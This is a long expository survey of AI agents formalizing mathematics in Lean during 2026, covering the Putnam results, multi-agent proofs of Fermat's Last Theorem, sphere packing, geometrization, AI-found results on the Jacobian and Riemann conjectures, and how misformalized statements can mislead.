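The basic agent's success fits a wider trend. In *Numina-Lean-Agent*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used Claude Code, Anthropic's general programming agent, with the language model Claude Opus 4.5 instead of training a prover. They gave it tools for using Lean, searching its libraries and consulting other models. It solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), the specialized systems AxiomProver and Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 12 and 11 respectively.

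The Seed-Prover team supplied the formal statements. The usual budget was about $50 per problem, but B6 got about $300 and A5 about $1,000. Most problems took between half an hour and five hours, while A5 took 34 hours.

Informal planning still mattered a lot. One of the agent's tools drafts a proof in ordinary language and revises it in response to a second model's criticism, for up to 20 rounds. The agent solved 11 problems with this tool and 4 without it. Revision also worked better than starting afresh. On problem B4, revision led to a formal proof within 5 rounds, while 10 independent attempts did not.

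The remaining problem, A5, is to find which pattern of rises and falls the largest number of permutations share. The answer is strict alternation, but the agent kept getting stuck on proving this. Liu, Zhou and colleagues thought it was losing track because its context was too long, so they gave that lemma alone to a separate agent, which proved it with an informal hint from another language model. No person supplied the mathematics, but people had watched the earlier attempts fail and decided how to divide the work.

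The same agent helped two experts formalize a recent paper on the Brascamp–Lieb inequalities, a family of results in analysis. In under two weeks they produced more than 8,000 lines of Lean. The agent added about 70 definitions, lemmas and theorems of its own, and corrected statements it found to be false. In one lemma about the zero-dimensional case, for example, it added the assumption that a parameter is zero. Such corrections are useful, but somebody then has to reread statements that a person has already approved.

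By November 2026 such proofs had become cheap. *Eureka* (2026) describes a free research service that runs an open-weight model in a similar loop. A user submits Lean statements with `sorry` in place of the proofs and gets back a completed file. On PutnamBench, a collection of past Putnam problems, it solves at least 99% at an average cost of $0.17 per problem, including failed attempts. AlphaProof had solved 56% of a sample from the same collection using 500 TPU days per problem. Part of the difference may be due to memorization, since solutions to past Putnam problems are easy to find online and language models were probably trained on many of them.

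## How AI agents formalized Fermat's Last Theorem

A single agent can keep track of the proof of a contest problem, but the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem rests on thousands of pages of mathematics, so many agents have to share the work and fit their results together. The theorem states that no positive integers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* for any integer *n* greater than 2. Pierre de Fermat wrote it in the margin of a book around 1637, and Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995.

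In August 2026, dozens of agents running Anthropic's language model Claude wrote a complete Lean proof in 11 days, with occasional instructions from a researcher. In a second run, which Anthropic published in November, 1,000 agents wrote another proof in 28.7 hours. No researcher steered them, but they started with much more of a plan than the agents in the first run.

### The proof they followed

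It is enough to prove the theorem when *n* is 4 or an odd prime, because every *n* greater than 2 is a multiple of one of these. For example, *a*^15 is (*a*^5)^3, so a solution for 15 would give a solution for 3.

Suppose that *a*^*p* + *b*^*p* = *c*^*p* for a large enough prime *p*. Then the equation *y*² = *x*(*x* − *a*^*p*)(*x* + *b*^*p*) describes a curve, the Frey curve, with properties that turn out to be impossible. Very roughly, the argument goes like this:

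- Results of Barry Mazur show that a certain algebraic object built from the curve, its mod *p* representation, doesn't break into smaller pieces.
- Wiles, partly with Richard Taylor, showed that the curve is modular. This means that the numbers of points on it modulo different primes match the coefficients of a modular form, a function with a great deal of symmetry.
- By a theorem of Kenneth Ribet, the mod *p* representation must then also come from a modular form of weight 2 and level 2. Weight and level are whole numbers that classify these functions.
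- No suitable modular form has that weight and level, so the curve can't exist and neither can the solution.

According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the agents followed Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor's 1995 account of the proof. They proved the big theorems only in the special cases that the argument needs.

The agents also built on human work in Lean. The opening reduction follows the blueprint of a project at Imperial College London, and the agents adapted 106 files from that project and from an earlier formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem for "regular" primes. Kevin Buzzard, the number theorist who leads the Imperial project, explains in Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog, that the new argument only works when the exponent *p* is at least 17. The earlier formalization covers the smaller odd primes, since the first prime that isn't regular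 is 37.

### Keeping dozens of agents on one proof

Tianyi Peng, a researcher at Anthropic, wanted to see whether Claude could make any progress on Fermat's Last Theorem. People wrote the one-line statement of the goal and no other mathematics or Lean. Peng's instructions were mostly about priorities, such as "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon".

Claude's first attempts failed. Anthropic reports that the agents had some early success but quickly lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab (2026), Peng's lab at Columbia University, says the agents also duplicated work. These attempts still supplied about 7% of the final proof, not counting boilerplate.

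The run succeeded after the agents switched to Prove2Me, a platform Peng had designed with several collaborators. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains that having many agents fill in the `sorry`s in shared files works badly because Lean has to recompile dependent files when someone changes a lemma, and agents who edit the same files get in each other's way. The platform therefore stores each statement separately from its proofs, and nobody can edit a statement after submitting it. A proof can use statements that nobody has proved yet.

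Chen and colleagues illustrate this with the Sensitivity Conjecture, which Hao Huang proved in 2019. If you pick more than half of the 2^*n* corners of an *n*-dimensional cube, at least one picked corner has √*n* or more picked neighbours. For example, if you pick three corners of a square (*n* = 2), the middle one has two picked neighbours, which is more than √2.

Huang's proof uses a matrix with one row and one column for each corner, whose entries are 1 or −1 for neighbouring corners and 0 otherwise. It needs three lemmas about eigenvalues, which are numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space:

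- Half of this matrix's eigenvalues are √*n* and the other half are −√*n*.
- If you delete *k* rows and the same *k* columns, the largest eigenvalue of what remains is at least the (*k* + 1)th largest of the original.
- The largest eigenvalue of what remains is at most the largest number of neighbours that any remaining corner has.

Deleting the corners you didn't pick removes fewer than half of the rows, so by the first two lemmas, the largest eigenvalue is still at least √*n*. The result then follows from the third lemma.

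As with a blueprint, an agent can submit this deduction before anyone has proved the lemmas. Whoever works on a lemma doesn't need to compile the main theorem, and the platform marks the theorem as proved once every lemma has a proof. The agents can also write most of the plan as they go.

In the Fermat run, the agents used this graph of statements to decide what to prove next. They wrote the intermediate statements themselves, and other agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it. Lean would never accept a proof of a false statement, but without these checks agents could spend hours looking for one. About an hour and a half before the run ended, an agent objected to a false lemma that another agent had approved. The reviewer had cancelled multiplication by *r* from both sides of an equation between maps, which isn't always allowed. On a 12-hour clock,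 for example, doubling 1 and doubling 7 both give 2, but 1 and 7 are different.

The agents were much worse at estimating how long the work would take. On the morning of the fifth day, they estimated in their shared plan that the rest of Mazur's theorem would take one to three weeks, but they finished it that evening. Another step, which they had also expected to take weeks, took two hours and sixteen minutes, mostly because an earlier proof already contained the hard part.

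The finished proof has 29,511 theorems and 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the length of Mathlib. Lean's kernel and an independent checker both accepted it, and its final statement matches Mathlib's statement of the theorem.

Prove2Me's share of the credit is hard to determine. Anthropic and DAPLab both credit it with rescuing the run, but each helped create it or employs people who did. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their smaller case studies can't separate the platform's effect from that of better models. The second run suggests that agents need some shared record of the project, though not necessarily the one Prove2Me provides.

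### What the second run started with

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a run without Prove2Me in which one agent led 999 helpers. The agents kept their Lean files in a shared repository and used an ordinary database to claim tasks, share notes and record finished work.

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Model | Internal model, roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 | Early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
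| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens (the pieces of text that the model writes) | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | A little under 2 million |
| Guidance during the run | Occasional instructions from a researcher | 19 automatic reminders of the time left |

The second run was about nine times as fast, but it also had many more agents working in parallel. It used a third as many tokens, which is a better measure of the work saved.

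The agents received the following mathematics at the start:

- 60 statements to prove, consisting of Fermat's Last Theorem and 59 intermediate milestones, each with a one-line informal description
- a one-sentence sketch of the classical route
- the definitions that the 60 statements use
- 47 lemmas with proofs from the first run

Anthropic also told the lead to split the problem into parts and assign them, and told the helpers to expect work from the lead. It gave no other advice about how to prove the theorem or organize the team.

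By one measure, the list contains very little strategy. If the second proof has a seventh as many theorems as the first, or about 4,200, the list covers fewer than 2% of them. The agents had to find and prove the rest.

I think this count is misleading, though, because the 59 milestones are not typical lemmas.

The milestones used in the second run mark out the main stages of the proof, so whoever wrote them had already decided which results to aim for and how general to make each one, and had to make the definitions fit together. In the first run, agents made these choices themselves and sometimes had to correct a false statement. The milestones probably came from the first proof. If so, the agents in the second run could also rely on all of them being true and provable.

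The second run began with the definitions, the route and the top layer of lemmas. The agents split the lemmas further, chose which known facts to use and found the proof steps. In the first run, they started with only the goal in Lean, but they could follow a published proof and reuse parts of human projects, and Peng sometimes told them what mattered most. The second run therefore had more strategy at the start, some of it probably produced by the first run's agents, but less human guidance along the way.

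The task was still hard with these inputs. The Chinese column 拆机笔记 (2026) reports in *AI30小时搞定费马大定理形式化，学数学还有用吗？* that 1,000 agents running Claude Opus 5.5, a less capable model, finished 26% of the task in 18 hours and then made little further progress. But the two successful runs differ in their models, tools and team sizes as well as their inputs, so we can't tell how much work the inputs saved. A run with Fable 5.2 and only the one-line goal would better test whether agents can plan such a formalization by themselves.

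### What Buzzard still has to do

Buzzard's project has £1 million from EPSRC, a British research funder, for five years from October 2024. The project was less than two years old when the first run finished. Buzzard had promised only to reduce the theorem to results that mathematicians knew by the 1980s, not a complete proof. According to Imperial College London's *Fermat's Last Theorem*, Richard Taylor planned essentially the whole route in discussions with Buzzard. This route is more modern than the one the agents followed, and it avoids Ribet's theorem.

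Buzzard congratulated Anthropic and wrote that mathematicians learned "essentially nothing" from the result. He had already been 99.9% sure that the proof was right, and most number theorists were completely sure. As far as he could tell, the formalization faithfully follows the early literature and adds nothing to it.

Buzzard had also promised to add basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib and to write an interactive document in which people can explore the modern proof. Both jobs are still unfinished. Anthropic published a written walk-through of its proof, but that proof follows the older approach, and Buzzard doubts that the company will write the document he has in mind.

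When Anthropic asked Claude to compare the proof's Lean code with the Imperial project's, Claude described its own code as "not readable as mathematics". Anthropic had removed the agents' comments before publication because they mixed mathematics with bookkeeping. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat a statement from another file word for word, and one basic lemma appears in over 300 files. The major theorems are also too specialized for Mathlib, whose maintainers want general versions. Updating to a newer version of Lean required changes to about a quarter of the proof files.

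Buzzard is nevertheless excited about using agents to check other parts of the mathematical literature, which he trusts less than Wiles's proof, and to find papers that depend on results "known to the experts" but never written down. Mathematicians would learn much more from formalizing this work than from formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem, because some of the arguments in it may be incomplete.

He also wondered whether Anthropic had spent more than his £1 million grant. The published figures are not enough to tell. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $40 per million output tokens. At that price, the first run's output would cost about $240,000 and the second's about $80,000. These estimates leave out the cost of the text that the agents read, and agents usually read far more than they write. The grant also pays for work that the agents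 didn't attempt.

Smaller projects can be cheap. Chen and colleagues report that in 13 days, six agents formalized a textbook on bandit algorithms, a topic in decision-making under uncertainty. The agents wrote 151,000 lines of Lean using two people's ordinary subscriptions, which cost about $400 in total.

### Sphere packing: a finished plan and half-finished code

People supplied considerably more of the strategy for another formalization, about the densest way to pack equal balls in eight-dimensional space. In 2016 Maryna Viazovska proved that no arrangement is denser than the E8 lattice, which fills π⁴/384 of the space, or about 25%.

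Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies showed in 2003 that certain functions give an upper bound on the density of every sphere packing. Such a function must never be positive at a distance of 1 or more from the origin, and its Fourier transform, which describes it as a combination of waves, must never be negative. Viazovska's key idea was a way to construct a function whose bound is exactly the density of the E8 packing.

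Viazovska and Sidharth Hariharan started formalizing the proof in March 2024. By early 2026 the human team had a detailed blueprint, the definitions, the statement of the theorem and about 20,000 lines of Lean. They had also adapted the proof to Mathlib. Some functions in the proof are integrals along paths in the complex plane, and the team chose rectangular paths because the library already had the theorem they needed for rectangles.

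Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues (2026) report in *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* that Gauss, a system from the company Math, Inc., then completed the proof in five days. Not all the remaining gaps were routine. One argument used a path that touches the real line, where the functions are undefined, and the human team hadn't yet formalized the theorem it required for paths of that shape. Gauss formalized that case and also proved a general result about modular forms that the blueprint mentioned but the main theorem didn't need.

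The code grew to 80,000 lines, and cutting it to 60,000 was harder than generating it. Gauss wrote some proofs that ran to hundreds of lines and also proved facts such as 4 = 2 + 2. Hariharan and colleagues were still investigating how closely the code follows the intended proof. They quote Avigad's remark that nobody had doubted Viazovska's result, and that the participants wanted to understand it better and build libraries for later work. Gauss finished the proof without fully achieving either aim, much as Claude did with Fermat's theorem.

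### Brascamp–Lieb: a plan that changed along the way

The Brascamp–Lieb project, in which two experts worked with a Claude-based agent for just under two weeks, also began with a blueprint. But the experts stayed involved throughout, giving hints and editing the plan, and one of them had written the paper they were formalizing. Liu and colleagues found that when asked to prove the final theorem directly, the agent often chose a poor formulation and got stuck.

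The agent also corrected statements and added its own lemmas, so people and the agent shared the strategy here, and their contributions would be hard to separate afterwards. The proof is far smaller than the two Fermat proofs, but it needed more continuous human attention than either.

### Geometrization: published strategy and a difficult statement

*A Lean Formalization of the Hamilton–Perelman Proof of Thurston's Geometrization Conjecture* (Liao, Qin and colleagues, October 2026) took its strategy from the literature, as the first Fermat run did. The theorem is that every orientable three-dimensional space that is finite in extent and has no edge splits into pieces that each have one of eight standard geometries. Richard Hamilton and Grigori Perelman proved this by changing the shape of a space over time so that its curvature tends to even out, and cutting the space where this process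 breaks down.

The formal proof follows this route. One step is to show that the doughnut-shaped surfaces along which it cuts the space are "incompressible", meaning that any loop on the surface that can shrink to a point in the surrounding space can also do so within the surface. Hamilton supposes that this fails and obtains an area *A* whose rate of change over time *t* is at most 3*A*/(4(*t* + *c*)) − π for some constant *c*. It follows that *A*/(*t* + *c*) + π log(*t* + *c*) never increases. But the logarithm grows without limit, so *A* would eventually have to be negative, which an area can't be.

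One AI agent wrote the Lean code in rounds while another compared its progress with a plan and looked for mistakes. The agents could build on an earlier formalization of the Poincaré conjecture. The human authors took responsibility for the statements and their mathematical meaning.

Checking the formal statement is a much bigger job for the geometrization theorem than for Fermat's theorem, whose statement is one line about whole numbers. The geometrization theorem involves manifolds, connected sums, torus decompositions and complete metrics, and a mistake in any of these definitions could change its meaning. Even a correct version involves choices. For example, Liao and colleagues don't require the family of cutting surfaces to be as small as possible, and a reader who expects the stricter version has to notice this in the Lean statement.

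## Theorems found by machines in 2026

The agents that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem and the geometrization theorem followed arguments that mathematicians had already published. In the second half of 2026, language models also settled famous open problems for which nobody had a working strategy. Lean confirmed some of these results within a day or so, before anyone understood them well. Figuring out afterwards why a proof works is a separate job, which Terence Tao calls digestion.

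### The Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that take several complex numbers and return equally many, using a polynomial formula for each. The conjecture was that if you can undo such a map near every point, then a single polynomial map undoes it everywhere. Squaring, a map of one number, can be undone near 2 by taking the positive root and near −2 by taking the negative root. No single rule undoes it everywhere, because 2 and −2 both give 4. This doesn't contradict the conjecture, because you can't undo squaring near 0.

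If the Jacobian determinant, a quantity built from the map's derivatives, is a nonzero constant, you can undo the map near every point.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample on 20 July 2026. The whole announcement was casual enough to become the title of an article, Monash Lens' *hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx*. He had used Claude Fable 5. According to Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, he credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Fable with the work that led to the map. The map takes (*x*, *y*, *z*) to these three numbers:

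```
(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
2x − 3x²y − x³z
```

The points (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) both map to (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second point, 1 + *xy* and 4 + 3*xy* are both −1/2, so the first formula gives −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, and the other two give 0. The Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, though this takes longer to work out by hand. People published Lean and other checks the same day, and Ramos and colleagues added one in Isabelle.

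Anyone can check the counterexample, but the formulas don't show why it works. The determinant could have had terms up to degree 18, so 1,329 coefficients all happen to cancel. Three polynomials of degree seven have only 360 coefficients to adjust. (Tao's figures are 1,299 and 120, but the first seems to be a slip and the second counts only one of the three polynomials.) Tao thought brute force was very unlikely to find such a map.

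A day after the announcement, Tao posted *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) on his blog, What's new. It retells a geometric account that others had already found, with as few unexplained coincidences as possible. The idea is to multiply a linear polynomial *L* by a quadratic polynomial *Q*. You can't recover *L* and *Q* from their product alone, because different pairs can have the same product. For example, (*t* − 1) times (*t* − 2)(*t* − 3) is the same cubic as (*t* − 2) times (*t* − 1)(*t* − 3).

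If you already know roughly what *L* and *Q* are, though, you can. A small change to the polynomials moves their roots only slightly, so you can still tell which root belongs to *L*, as long as *L* and *Q* have no root in common. You could also double *L* and halve *Q* without changing the product. Tao rules out both problems with one equation. He writes *L* as *az* + *bw* and *Q* as *cz*² + *dzw* + *ew*², and requires that

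*a*²*e* − *abd* + *b*²*c* = 1.

Multiplication now has the properties a counterexample needs, except that it acts on the wrong space. The five coefficients satisfy one equation, so they form a four-dimensional space, but no change of coordinates turns it into ordinary four-dimensional space. Tao therefore restricts to the slice where *ad* + *bc* = 1, which fixes one coefficient of the product.

The slice is ordinary three-dimensional space. If *a* is not 0, you can solve the two equations for *d* and *e*, so *b* and *c* are free. If *a* is 0, the equations become *b*²*c* = 1 and *bc* = 1, which force *b* and *c* to be 1 and leave *d* and *e* free. Each value of *a* therefore gives a plane, and a short calculation shows that the planes fit together smoothly. In the new coordinates, multiplying *L* by *Q* is Fable's map, apart from trivial changes.

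Up to symmetry there are three kinds of slice, and only one of them gives ordinary space. Tao can verify this by calculation but has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it. *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, takes a different approach that explains which products of *x*, *y* and *z* appear in the formulas, but not their coefficients. In Tao's account, the coefficients also come out of the calculation.

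### 722 papers in one day

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 722 papers on 372 open problems in OpenAI's release of 6 October. OpenAI had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems. It reported full solutions for 63% of the 372, or about 6% of the problems the model tried, and solutions of special cases for another 27% of the 372.

The model received very little guidance. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives the average computation as roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000. But OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results, along with summaries of the model's reasoning, so outsiders can't check how much of the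 strategy was in the other prompts.

One of the most striking results is about the Riemann hypothesis. The zeros of the zeta function, a function of complex numbers, determine how regularly the primes are spaced. The "nontrivial" zeros all have a real part between 0 and 1, and according to the Riemann hypothesis the real part is always exactly 1/2. OpenAI's model proved in 199 pages that it is never above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously excluded only a thin region near real part 1, which narrows as the imaginary part grows.

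This gives a better estimate of how many primes there are. There are about 1.8 × 10^22 primes up to 10^24. The standard formula is off by at most roughly 10^21 if no zero of the zeta function has a real part above 7/8, and by at most roughly 10^12 if the Riemann hypothesis is true. Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who said nobody had imagined proving the weaker result without proving the full hypothesis too. The result did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure, so it probably took much more than three hours.

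Mathematicians first looked for mistakes and tried to work out which papers mattered. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three papers and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. Some papers also depend on others in the release. For example, the paper on Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether an algorithm can tell which equations have fractional solutions, relies on two of the model's other new theorems.

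About 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. In mid-November, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) noted that nobody had yet systematically tested many of the Lean files.

### Local smoothing

OpenAI released its next major results more slowly. On 18 October its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A Lean version followed the next day, whereas the volunteers in the Liquid Tensor Experiment had needed nineteen months to formalize Scholze's theorem. OpenAI published both the original proof and the Lean version on 26 October.

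When a circular ripple on a pond runs inwards, it makes a sharp peak at the centre, but a moment later it has spread out again. The conjecture limits how concentrated waves can be on average over a period of time, and this limit is much stricter than the one for a single instant.

Local smoothing also implies the Kakeya conjecture, which says, roughly, that a set containing a needle in every direction can't be too small. You can think of a wave as a combination of narrow beams. If beams in many directions could crowd into a very small region, the wave would stay concentrated for longer than local smoothing allows. The three-dimensional case of the conjecture was not proved until 2025, and the new theorem settles it in every dimension.

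OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". The company asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who organize groups of people to understand the results. The experts also advised on how to release each one. In this case, people planned how to work through the proof before it was public.

### The Riemann hypothesis

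On 20 November, Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which is the same statement for a larger family of functions. The only written account was a four-page announcement. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Alpöge's attempts to get a readable version from Claude had produced more than 250,000 pages, so he released only the Lean proof, which has 17 million lines.

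Alpöge chose the problem, which had fascinated him all his life, and he contributed much more to the strategy than OpenAI seems to have done through its prompts. He knew a simplified setting in which two ideas together gave an easy proof of a related theorem, and he guided Claude towards a similar situation for the zeta function. Claude then worked out most of the remaining argument, including parts that rely on mathematics Alpöge says he has not mastered. The dated steps of their work run from 6 October, the day of OpenAI's release, to 16 November.

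Within a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, and two programs had confirmed that it proves Mathlib's own statement of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted long before. Several independent checkers also accepted the proof, including one that is itself formally verified, according to Breitner's *Riemann con leche* (2026). A sceptic therefore has to read only a short statement and its definitions, not the proof's 17 million lines.

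That same day, Alpöge and his collaborators also released two results about fluids. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, lists the three by how well digested they were:

- The proof that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, can break down in finite time has a human-readable paper.
- The proof of the same for the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction, has a paper that is "technically human-readable". Its strategy is broadly clear. A computer finds an approximate solution that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, and a rigorous argument shows that an exact solution lies nearby.
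- The proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis existed only in Lean.

Work on understanding the Riemann proof began immediately, with a lot of help from AI. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three stages. The first shows that there are ranges of numbers *x*, arbitrarily far out, throughout which certain sums over primes stay below a bound that grows only slightly faster than √*x*. The second shows that a zero with real part above 1/2 would push the sums over this bound, so there is no such zero. The third rules out nontrivial zeros with real part below 1/2, because a symmetry of the zeta function would give each one a partner with real part above 1/2. The last two stages are fairly standard, so nearly all the difficulty is in the first.

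Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) is a longer guide, written with three AI systems, that had 265 pages by 22 November. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, which it reduces to thirteen other statements without proving any of them outright. Readers can follow how the proof ends and see what the rest must achieve, but they still have to rely on Lean for the central part.

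On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, published a version of the Lean proof with about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. A more readable edition has 300,000 lines. Alpöge had predicted that people would soon simplify the proof massively, and within a week they had made it far shorter. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years.

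### When the Lean proof and the written proof differ

Suppose someone tries to prove that *n*² + *n* is even for every whole number *n* by writing "*n*² is even and *n* is even, so their sum is even." This is wrong, because *n* can be odd. A language model asked to translate the argument into Lean might instead write *n*² + *n* as *n*(*n* + 1) and use the fact that one of two neighbouring numbers is even. Lean would accept this proof, but the written argument would still be wrong.

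Simon DeDeo and Eamon Duede argued in 2026 that a formal proof need not match any human one. Jiang and colleagues had already encountered this correspondence problem in 2022, when incorrect draft proofs sometimes led to valid formal proofs.

The same issue has come up in a much more important case. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarizes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who show that the Lean proof OpenAI published doesn't correspond to the written one. The mismatch doesn't cast doubt on the theorem, because the Lean proof doesn't depend on the written one. But anyone who studies the written proof to learn why the theorem is true is relying on an argument that Lean hasn't checked.

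Torres points out that the Riemann proof avoided this problem because it came without a written proof. The problem will arise once people start explaining it. A guide like Rubinstein's is the beginning of a written proof, and someone has to compare each part of it with the Lean code. The illustrated map makes this easier by linking its steps to the relevant lines. A similar question arises even for the shortened Lean proof, because the checkers confirm that it proves the same theorems as the original, but not whether it does so for the same reasons.

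### What mathematicians should keep

Mathematicians had started to worry about the effects of AI before any of these results came out. In June 2026 an international group published the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed. Tao, Scholze and Buzzard were among those who signed. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* lists the five risks in the declaration:

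- unreliable results, because a convincing proof can contain an almost invisible error
- missing credit for the human work that models build on
- dependence on closed commercial systems and expensive computing
- distorted incentives, when companies announce results in press releases and blog posts instead of journals
- a loss of autonomy in research

Lean helps a lot with the first risk and hardly at all with the others. In the October release, for example, people could recheck any result with a complete Lean proof, but they couldn't use the model that found it.

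Some mathematicians think that addressing even the first risk takes more than Lean. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman objects that people treated OpenAI's problems as solved on the day of the release. Friedman believes theorems that Lean has verified, but considers doing so "basically an appeal to authority". In his view, mathematicians learn by trying to refute a claim. Someone who tries to picture a straight line meeting a circle in three points, for instance, soon sees why it can't. A Lean certificate shows that the attempt would fail, but doesn't provide that experience.

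This seems right to me as an argument about understanding, but it is weaker as an argument about reliability, because human readers miss errors too. On the day Alpöge published his proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. According to Torres, the mathematician Brian Conrad had already spent months on the draft, yet readers with AI models found problems in it in about eight hours.

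The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who had worked on the Liquid Tensor Experiment, called the Riemann proof "gorgeous" because it brings together so much of the last 50 years of number theory. Alpöge admitted to a sense of loss, but expects far greater discoveries across science. In June, Tao had predicted large collaborations in which people do the creative parts and AI does most of the technical work, but in the October results the model seems to have supplied most of the creative parts as well.

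De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, ask whether AI is about to "solve" mathematics, as many people say it has solved chess and Go. The comparison is limited because a chess program only has to win, whereas mathematicians also want ideas they can use elsewhere. A Lean file that nobody understands provides few of those.

Companies have started to respond to some of these concerns. For the October release, OpenAI consulted the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence at the Institute for Advanced Study. The company set up rules for revising and citing the papers, promised better exposition and citations, and said it would pay for workshops and conferences on understanding major results produced by AI.

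## Wrong statements and faulty proof checkers

People react to Lean proofs from AI companies in two opposite ways. Some assume that a paper with a Lean proof must be correct, and others assume that a system with recent bugs can't tell them much. Kevin Buzzard, in his November post on Xena, thinks both are too simple. He proposes four questions to ask about any Lean proof, especially one that an AI system wrote:

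1. Does the formal statement match the theorem in the paper?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

Programs can do most of the work for the last three. The first needs a reader who understands both the mathematics and Lean.

### Fermat's Last Theorem with zeros

Buzzard's example of a wrong statement is this version of Fermat's Last Theorem:

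`∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

A formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem might say that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ ≠ *c*ⁿ for all natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* and all *n* > 2. In Lean this statement is false, because the natural numbers ℕ include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles it because it is well formed. The correct version also requires *a*, *b* and *c* to be positive.

Nobody can prove this version, so someone would eventually notice the mistake. A wrong statement that is true is more dangerous. For example, someone might add the missing condition but write "there is an *n* ≥ 3" where the theorem has "for every *n* ≥ 3". The new statement follows from the case *n* = 3, which mathematicians have known since the 18th century. Lean would accept that proof, and the file could still be named `FermatsLastTheorem`.

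Yanahama and Sannai (2026), in *Lean Atlas*, list the main kinds of misformalization that researchers have reported:

- a definition that doesn't match the usual one
- a missing or extra assumption
- a different goal from the intended one
- "for every" and "there is" in the wrong place or order
- the wrong kind of number or other object

The last kind is easy to miss. Unless you specify otherwise, Lean treats 3 and 2 as natural numbers and rounds their quotient down, so it can prove that 3/2 = 1. Yanahama and Sannai also cite Boris Alexeev, who found many misformalizations while working on Erdős problems in Lean. Some had the wrong boundary, some lacked an assumption that the original left unstated, and some reformulated the problem into a different one.

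The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a checklist for people who think they have proved something, also warns that names can mislead. Anyone can define a complicated statement and call it `TheRiemannHypothesis`. Someone can also redefine the natural numbers or addition so that a line looks exactly like Fermat's Last Theorem but means something else.

### Thousands of lines of definitions

A mathematician who knows Lean would probably spot the zeros at once. Checking a statement is much harder when Mathlib lacks the definitions it needs, because the reader then has to check those too. Buzzard mentions a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem about shapes defined by polynomial equations. The statement alone relies on over 10,000 lines of code that are not in Mathlib.

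Another of Buzzard's examples is the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem lists several infinite families and 26 exceptions, the sporadic groups. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof. The file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated Lean library, and about 5,600 of those lines are crucial because they contain the definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

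He thinks by far the best evidence for the statement is that Axiom's system proved it. This makes sense for some mistakes. If the definition of a sporadic group described some other group, the real one would be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false and so unprovable. But if a definition were loose enough to let in groups that don't belong, the theorem would only become easier to prove. The Hodge conjecture has no proof, so its 10,000 lines lack even this evidence.

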